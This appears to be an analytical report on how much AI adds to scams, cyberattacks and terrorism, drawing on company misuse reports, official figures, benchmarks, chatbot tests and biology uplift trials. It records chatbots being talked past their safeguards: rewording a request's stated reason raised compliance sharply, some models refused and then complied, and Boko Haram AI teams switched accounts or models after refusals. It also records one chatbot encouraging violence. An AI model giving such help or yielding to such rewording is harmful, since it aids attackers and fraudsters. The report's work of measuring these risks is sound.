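If AI took over the conversations, senior operators would probably be the main bottleneck. Insiders in all 145 interviews stressed that syndicates reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. These operators have to notice when a victim hesitates and improvise. A syndicate could promote some of its chatters, but training them would take time.

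Keeping a human for the last stage also helps syndicates avoid AI companies' safeguards. No closed model in *Cheap Date?* reached the request for money, and Anthropic told Greenberg that its newer Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scam conversations. Gressel's team replied that this figure probably applies to whole scams, including the request to invest. The trust-building stage looks like ordinary friendship. The team ran 250 artificial conversations from the first two stages through three companies' content filters, which flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason. One filter classed a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

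Fake trading platforms are too cheap to limit the scale of these scams. A trafficked Chinese worker had heard that a copy of one, with its source code, cost a little over $200. Laundering is harder, since every extra victim's money has to pass through accounts that banks, exchanges and police may freeze. But scammers had already moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through linked accounts in four years, so the established syndicates have plenty of capacity. New entrants may be able to buy what they lack, as UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, reports that syndicates increasingly sell services and fraud tools to others.

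The supply of victims is also limited, but AI could enlarge it. Workers now drop unpromising people early because the conversations take so much labour. If a long conversation costs $500 in labour and one target in 50 pays, the average payment must exceed $25,000 for the scam to make a profit. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the threshold falls to $2,500. Scammers could then profit from people with modest savings, and total losses could rise even if the average victim loses less.

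Finding those people still costs money. Insiders said the identity documents for a new profile cost $70 to $100, and a language model does not reduce that price. Rival syndicates would also send more messages to the same lonely people, some of whom would learn to ignore such messages.

### Signs of change in 2026

The clearest evidence that one worker can target a great many people comes from *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the American documentary series Frontline that DVB republished. Traffickers had taken Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that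 he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

That is well over 1,600 people a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. The records don't include a comparable month without the software, and bulk messaging is older than language models. But one worker could hardly have held conversations in so many languages without help.

The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that the same software translates and generates replies and also tracks employees' performance. The tracking suggests that syndicates still expected to employ people. Supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks while Koorimannil typed.

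There is little sign that scam compounds are cutting staff. In 2026 the head of the UN's migration agency said it was seeing many more cases of people forced into scam work, the German broadcaster DW reported. Job advertisements linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and other European languages, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, even though translation is one of the tasks AI does best. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. Some older sites have emptied, but raids can explain that. Frontline found the streets of KK Park deserted after soldiers raided the compound, which had held thousands of workers, and nobody knew where all the workers had gone.

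So far this looks more like expansion than replacement. It is much less clear how much of the expansion is due to AI, because the compounds had been multiplying since the pandemic. The rise in losses could also come from more workers, better organisation or wider coverage in the estimates.

The closest example of AI replacing human scammers is a network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). More than 4,700 AI characters on the apps interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. AI ran the conversations, and a person stepped in briefly when a user needed convincing that someone real was there, which iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026) calls an "authenticity layer". Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new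 and warns that they are not typical. This operation kept up thousands of conversations without a compound full of captives, using AI for the stage that syndicates in 2025 still left to people.

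## Company misuse reports and crime records

Criminals who use a commercial chatbot leave a record of their requests with the company that runs it. AI companies study these records, ban accounts and publish a few of the cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked from Poipet, a Cambodian city with a history of scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, invent personas, and make images of passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also used it for office work, such as recording workers' debts and fines, and to advertise jobs that came with flights, meals and visas.

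A syndicate could have hired or forced translators, designers and clerks to do nearly all of this, so AI seems mostly to have replaced human labour. The savings may still have let the network reach more people, but OpenAI could not tell how many more. It knew about the victims only from what the scammers typed, which suggested that there were hundreds of targets and that some had lost thousands of dollars.

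Two of the seven cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are scams, and both probably came from Cambodia too. One was a fake dating agency for young Indonesian men. Men who clicked on its advertisements first talked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to human staff and automated replies on Telegram. Finally, a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to write a daily report that gave each man a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take from him at the end.

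The other scam targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. Fake lawyers offered to recover the money and asked for fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, and sometimes asked it to write replies in the style of a lawyer.

OpenAI did not think AI-written material was decisive in these cases. Paid advertisements seem to have brought the dating agency most of its targets. In a Russian propaganda case, some posts from a single batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular. This fits the view that distribution is often the bottleneck. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), also found that a Cambodian scam network was using AI to make its existing work faster and more accurate.

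Another case shows how little a refusal can achieve. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and could use other AI models. A smaller group without those resources might have given up.

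### New ability or more speed

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about hackers. In its September 2026 report, which also described the fake dating apps, it tries to measure uplift and concludes that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals.

Its best evidence is what small numbers of people managed to do. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it to break into at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions, from another target, a campaign management platform.

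Anthropic also banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

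The results are impressive, but Anthropic does not know what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Its informed opinion is that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier, but it has not measured this. ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts. The activist had built a custom tool to search for exposed passwords to AI services, and may already have been a capable programmer.

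The distinction between new ability and speed is also not clear-cut, because speed can determine whether an attack succeeds. If a company takes a day to notice a stolen login token, an attack that needs a week will probably fail and one that needs three hours will probably succeed, even if both consist of the same familiar steps. Speed adds a lot of harm when defenders would otherwise have had time to react, but little when the attacker would have succeeded anyway.

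Google has described a similar case, in which an attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) cites the case in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* as a sign that AI is changing the pace of hacking.

### What the companies can and cannot see

The published cases are a small and unusual selection, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how many people misused Claude and how many of them the company caught, so a rise could mean more crime or better detection.

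These reports contain hardly anything about violent extremists. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and weapons, but has no category for terrorism. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions cases tied to Yemen and Iran, but a link to either country does not show that the user was a terrorist. OpenAI's seven cases from February were two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one attempt to approach American officials and policy analysts. Extremists may use these services less than fraudsters do, or the companies may catch fewer of them or prefer not to publish such cases.

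A company also sees only what happens on its own service. It may see a scammer translate a message but not whether the victim paid. It cannot see how people use open-weight models on their own computers, and many users move between several models. Even the account activity it sees may be misleading, because criminals steal customers' access keys. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network only after a tip from WhatsApp.

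The companies also have an interest in how people read these reports, since each wants to look vigilant. A company that says its model gave a lone hacker the power of a state agency is also advertising the model, while one that says AI added only a little efficiency may reassure regulators. These interests could lead companies to either overstate or understate AI's contribution, so it is hard to know which way to correct for them. Hughes and colleagues, who studied cybercrime forums, similarly complain that the security industry can gain by presenting small experiments as a major trend.

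### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Official figures cover many more incidents than the company reports, but they contain less information about AI. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in all of September, or about ten a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and fewer than 200 a month from April to June.

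Nippon.com says only that many of these breaches are "thought" to involve AI. The figures also count reports rather than attacks, so if hackers break into a cloud provider that serves 200 companies, all 200 may have to report a breach. This may have happened often, since Nippon.com later reported a surge in breaches through outside contractors, in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The number of separate attacks may therefore have grown much less than fivefold. However, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, which include some of the most attractive targets.

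Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked the rise to AI more directly. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and break in. They ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability".

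The NCSC did not publish a count, and its earlier statements make the size of the rise harder to judge. On 3 November its chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, although AI was helping people find far more. Three weeks later the agency said the marked rise had begun in September.

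Both statements could be true. The effect may have taken several weeks to show up in the agency's records. Or hackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise much faster than attacks as a whole.

People tend to confuse the number of attacks that involve AI, the rise in attacks since hackers took up AI, and the number of attacks that AI has added. Suppose a country has 100 attacks a month before hackers take up AI and 160 afterwards, and AI plays a part in 90 of the 160. Suppose hackers would have carried out 25 of the extra attacks without AI, because of a newly discovered flaw in popular software. Then 90 attacks a month involve AI and the monthly total has risen by 60, but AI has added only 35.

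A rise that follows the spread of AI is still evidence that AI contributed, and the evidence is stronger when investigators find that attackers used AI tools, as the NCSC did. But publicity may also have led more companies to look for breaches and report them, and defenders' own AI may have uncovered breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It would help to compare attacks that AI makes much easier with attacks it hardly affects. If only the first kind rose, a general increase in crime or reporting would be a poor explanation.

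Fraud is harder to count because the figures depend largely on victims' reports. Victims deceived by a good imitation seldom know whether a model wrote the messages, so an official category for AI fraud would mostly contain clumsy cases and those that police later solved. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance cites an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, that scams using AI take 4.5 times as much money as other scams. Large, well-run syndicates are probably quicker to adopt AI and would take more money per scam with or without it, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the difference.

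### What criminals tell each other

The study of cybercrime forums by Hughes and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because neither a company nor a victim chose the material. They searched their archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language instructions. They kept the 97,895 discussion threads dated from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025.

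A computer program sorted these by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They picked 600 at random, and a language model picked the rest because they appeared to be about vibe coding or hacking with AI. The model put only 2.7% of all the threads in that group, and about a fifth of those turned out to be irrelevant. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

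Hughes and colleagues found that the threads the model picked gave a "wholly misleading" impression on their own. These threads were longer and more detailed than the random ones, and they made vibe coding look central when it was a small part of what people discussed. Company misuse reports probably mislead in the same way, since they also start from interesting uses of AI.

The forums were full of advertisements for "dark AI", models that supposedly had no safeguards and knew about crime. Users often asked for free access to these models but rarely discussed whether they were useful. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Most people who used AI chose ordinary commercial products, and the researchers found encouraging signs that safeguards on those products were hindering criminals.

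They also expect competition between criminals to limit how much harm automation adds. For example, people who rent out networks of hijacked computers compete for machines to hijack, so if AI lets each of them work faster, they may mostly take machines from each other. Total harm would then rise less than each criminal's output does.

The attacks of autumn 2026 have probably made this study's finding of little disruption out of date. Hughes and colleagues added a second sample that ran to 10 July 2026 and found a rapid rise in talk about Claude early that year, but the sample ended two months before the rise that the NCSC reported. Anyone can now download software that automates most steps of an attack, which is closer to the "crime-gang-in-a-box" that the researchers treated as hypothetical.

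They expected AI to intensify and enlarge existing kinds of cybercrime, which is consistent with the NCSC's finding that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster. It is less clear whether beginners still gain as little from AI as they did in 2025. The activist's attacks suggest that one person can now do a great deal, but forum posts are a poor way to find out how many such people there are, and professional gangs may not discuss their methods in public at all.

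In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week after its November finding, the NCSC warned of a further jump in what AI could do. The finding of "no new capability" describes the attacks the agency had seen by then, and may not hold for attackers with newer models.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, possibly the largest theft ever. The hackers were North Korean, so this was a state operation rather than ordinary organised crime, but we can use Binance's account of the break-in to ask which steps needed AI.

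The operation began in June. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into the computers of two Binance engineers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. They eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

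Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that every step except the one on 20 October was conventional. The hackers used a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a tampered tool for installing software, reused passwords, and an overly broad permission to change Binance's systems. "None of it required a model," Segal said. To Segal, the new part was that the hackers had used the victim's own AI against it.

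This is a good argument that the hackers could have done most of it without AI, but it does not show that they did. A model could have helped write the recruiter's messages or the coding exercise, and might have saved them weeks. Segal also sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews, although the list of steps fits Binance's account.

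Others were more willing to attribute the theft to AI. Lee accepted that nobody had confirmed the hackers used AI, but thought it very likely because they had broken into one of the best-defended exchanges in the world. That is weak evidence, since skilled hackers broke into well-defended companies before language models existed. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that the industry was suffering three or four hacks a day as AI helped attackers, according to Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*. That could be true of the industry even if AI played no part in this theft. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, treated AI mostly as a danger that would soon make such thefts worse.

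The step that did involve AI does not fit the usual idea of uplift well, because the hackers used Binance's tool and did not need a model of their own. It still counts towards added harm, because Binance would not have had the tool without language models. AI could account for the whole $6.3 billion if the tool was the only practical way to reach the other engineers' computers, but it added almost nothing if the hackers would have got there with another stolen password. They had been at work for more than four months and had several other methods, so the second possibility seems more likely, though it cannot be confirmed.

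### AI on the defenders' side

The Binance case also matters for defence, because an AI tool with access to a company's systems can help whoever breaks in. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed the theft on engineers' reliance on AI to write software. According to a survey that Binance cites, more than 80% of developers use AI in their work but fewer than 40% use it for advanced security testing.

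The clearest gain for defenders is in finding and repairing software flaws. Large software companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a repair protects only those who install it, and criminals can study the update to learn what was wrong, so organisations that update slowly could end up worse off.

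Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more for now because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker can let an AI agent try thousands of things and lose little when most fail, but a hospital can't let one experiment with its patient records that way. Chismon was writing about computer break-ins, and the balance could be different for fraud, where the defender is often a person deciding whether to believe a message.

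Someone who receives a message can ask a chatbot whether it looks like a scam. This could prevent a good deal of harm if it is common, but comparing the number of people who check for scams with the number who run them would not show which side gains more. One scammer's account can reach hundreds of people, while a check usually protects one, and many of those who check were already suspicious and might not have paid anyway. Victims who have fallen in love with a scammer are probably the least likely to ask.

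## Tests of whether AI helps more than a web search

Terrorists were finding instructions and studying targets online long before chatbots existed, so people usually respond to warnings about AI by objecting that anything a chatbot provides was already on the internet. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, and other experts point out that even without AI, a would-be attacker can fairly easily find out how to make a bomb.

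Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of this information. But Hadley says chatbots make the search faster, easier and more complete, so people who lacked the time or ability can get much further. Hadley worries even more that chatbots can coach people through conversation, which a manual cannot do.

If the objection is right, people with a chatbot should do no better than people with only a search engine, and researchers can test this. One way is to compare a chatbot's answers to dangerous questions with what a search finds. This is more informative than only recording whether the chatbot answers, since a search might return the same answer. A randomised trial is better still. Researchers give people the same task and decide by lot who may use AI. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't,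 and drawing lots spreads such differences roughly evenly between the two groups.

### A benchmark for terrorism

In July 2026 Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, published a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. It covered 26 of about 150 ways in which terrorists might misuse AI (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). The researchers put questions to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. As a baseline, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person might have found in a similar time. The grade was meant to reflect how much the model added to those search results.

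About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. That figure is a share of answers, although DW reported that about a third of chatbots might help extremists. The models refused fully in 57% of answers, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway. Results differed widely between models. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude came out safest.

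The average is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get, because it gives little-used models the same weight as very popular ones and includes two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model was asked the same number of questions, and every compliant answer from those two was usable, then about 27% of the answers from the other 25 models were usable, compared with 32% for the full set.

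The grading is more open to question, because when Tech Against Terrorism announced the results, it did not say whether people or software graded the answers, or how often two graders agreed. Since 57% of the answers were outright refusals, the graders must have judged about three-quarters of the remaining 43% to be more useful than a search. That could be correct, but lenient graders or search software that missed good sources would produce the same result.

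The benchmark also assessed the accuracy of answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, because a confident mistake doesn't help an attacker. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate practical detail. These results are worrying, but each model answered about 90 questions in all, so one such answer is weak evidence of how often a user would get that kind of help.

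The models' safeguards were also uneven. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring guns. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or using AI agents to plan one. Changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Hadley thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

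A low refusal rate matters more for some subjects than others. A knife attack takes so little knowledge that a helpful answer may add almost nothing. Advice on secrecy could add more, because fear of discovery held back even Aum Shinrikyo, despite its money and scientists.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked questions only in English and never followed up. That is reasonable for how often models comply, since a persistent user would probably get more out of them. It is less convincing for how much more the models help than a web search, because that estimate depends on the quality of the searches and the grading.

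### Ten popular chatbots

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published the results of tests on the chatbots that most people use. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they opened accounts for two invented 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 answers from ten chatbots. MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026) reports that the tests used nine scenarios for each country, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

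Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Claude did best, refusing in 49 of 72 cases, as Gizmodo reports, and discouraging violence in 76% of its answers.

Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered its chatbot, Gemini. It said its current model responded properly to the vast majority of the same requests and gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web would provide. Another company replied that its policies already barred its chatbots from helping with violence and that it was still improving them.

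Google's second point is the "already online" objection again, and it can't be settled with this test. CCDH and CNN judged whether an answer would help an attacker, but apparently didn't check what a search engine would have given the same child. Perplexity, one of the two most helpful chatbots, is built around web search, so at least some of its help was probably ordinary search results.

The test is much better evidence about safeguards. If a 13-year-old hints at a school shooting, a chatbot should not go on to discuss weapons, even if the same facts are in a library. IBTimes UK also reports that the chatbot Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. Search engines do not normally urge users to attack people, so this would be a new kind of harm even if the chatbot gave only information that was already available elsewhere.

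### Trials on paper and on screen

Most trials of whether AI helps people do something dangerous have been about biology, where developers and governments fear the worst outcomes. The first trials found little effect. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, asked 36 people in small teams to write plans for a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. One model slightly lowered the plans' average score and another slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals hindered some teams.

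OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. These gains were again too small to rule out chance.

A trial of later models found a large difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of hard problems to solve on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

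The headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate". That number compares odds:

odds = chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong answer

Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, and those with AI were right just over 17% of the time. AI led to about three and a half times as many right answers, though novices who had it were still wrong more than four times out of five. Multiplying the internet-only odds of about 0.05 by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to being right 18% of the time, close to the reported figure.

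The novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that both groups attempted. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison may be unfair to them. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices did not always know when to trust the models.

AI failed to help on only one set of problems, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the scientific paper on which the task was based. Novices with only the internet scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers suggest that handing over the paper removed the need to search for it. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other problems may have come from finding and selecting information that was already public. The objection would then be right about where the information was, but its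 conclusion that a chatbot adds nothing would be wrong. This is only one exercise, though. The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

The design had other weaknesses. Only 47 of the 57 participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two by a fixed rule. The internet-only participants could have used a chatbot privately, although most of those who did the written problems were hourly staff with little reason to cheat. The researchers emphasise that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

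In other trials, people wrote better plans with AI. Britain's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. When Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but the assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

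### Trials in a laboratory

A plan is useful only to someone with the skill to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees attempted a basic laboratory exercise of a kind they had never done before, using either an AI model or only the internet. About ten people took part, so the study could detect only a very large effect.

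Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours every weekday in a fully equipped laboratory, working on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless research materials.

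The researchers gave participants only safety training and a short course on using AI, and left them to choose their own methods and materials. Seventy-seven people could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

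Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily account for the difference, and the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

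People with AI did better on the individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also completed more steps of the other tasks, even when they did not finish. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from about three-quarters as likely to a little over two and a half times as likely, so the trial is consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but probably not with a fivefold one.

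This result surprised most specialists. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had overestimated both groups, expecting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks.

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI lost confidence in it, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

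But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice and sometimes recommended the wrong materials. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of the problem, and better models could remove some of the rest. The same trial with models from late 2026 might well find a larger effect.

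Some participants could also have used AI better. Two in five of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph of their experiments for it to examine. However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so more use alone does not seem to improve results.

It is hard to run trials like this fast enough to keep up with the technology. One of the researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. The researcher proposes a new trial every six months to check whether scores on cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

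### From a usable answer to an attack

Someone who completed every task in the Active Site laboratory would still have been far from making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate exercises. Participants did not have to buy supplies without arousing suspicion, combine the steps into one project, hide their work or risk arrest.

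Specialists seem to expect much of the benefit from AI to be lost between success in the laboratory and an actual outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is a judgement from people who had overestimated the results of the first trial. Even if they are right, a doubled risk of an outbreak would be a very large added harm.

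Most terrorist attacks are far simpler than that, so there are fewer steps between an answer and an attack, but the answer can also add less. AI advice probably matters most for attacks of moderate difficulty, where a person can get the materials but doesn't know what to do with them. Homemade bombs are the obvious example, and models refused questions about them most often in the counter-terrorism benchmark. Researchers couldn't ethically run a trial in which novices build bombs, so evidence on such attacks will have to come from comparisons of answers and from real cases.

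Dass told DW that AI was unlikely to make attacks more successful, because success depends on many things besides information. Dass expects more attacks that involve AI but not necessarily many more attacks. The trials are compatible with that view but cannot confirm it. Participants had agreed to attempt the task they were given, so the trials could not measure whether a chatbot's help leads people who would otherwise have given up to attempt an attack.

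The trials are also better evidence about people acting alone than about organised groups. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask anyone for help, whereas a member of an armed movement can ask an experienced comrade. But a movement that has lost its specialists, as Islamic State did at Mosul, may gain more from a model than the novices in the trials did, because its remaining members have practical experience and would be better at recognising bad advice.

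## Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Former Boko Haram members say the movement set up teams to question chatbots, even though it has plenty of experienced fighters to ask for advice. Boko Haram has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and driven about 3.1 million from their homes, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and a group known as JAS.

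Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published her report on Boko Haram's use of AI on 10 July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions. She told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she could get people to talk only because she had worked on the movement for almost a decade, and that she still had to build a lot of trust. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, says the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

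Sources give different dates for her interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 dates the latest to mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. A New York Times passage quoted by skybrian places them in the year before publication.

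According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which carries an interview with Juelich by the news agency AFP, the study covers the use of AI in 2023 and 2024, and one former member could also speak about 2025. The earlier years are probably when the events happened, so most of the interviews seem to have taken place in 2025 or later, a year or more after much of what the members described.

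### Trainers, laptops and AI teams

Former ISWAP members said that foreign Islamic State operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI. HSToday reports that 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. A former member told Juelich that the trainers used a projector to show "the top people" how a chatbot worked. Islamic State also gave lessons online and supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Former JAS members said they had learned from other jihadist contacts.

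Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people, choosing trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, which reposts an article from The New Humanitarian. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, which let the leaders keep control of the technology. Fighters passed their questions up to a commander or the AI team, who asked a model and sent back the answer.

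The teams used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about weapons or attacks, but former members described the refusals as manageable, since trained users could often get round them or try another account or another company's model. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner. DeepSeek is Chinese and the other products are American, which is one reason for the calls for joint action by the two countries reported in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026).

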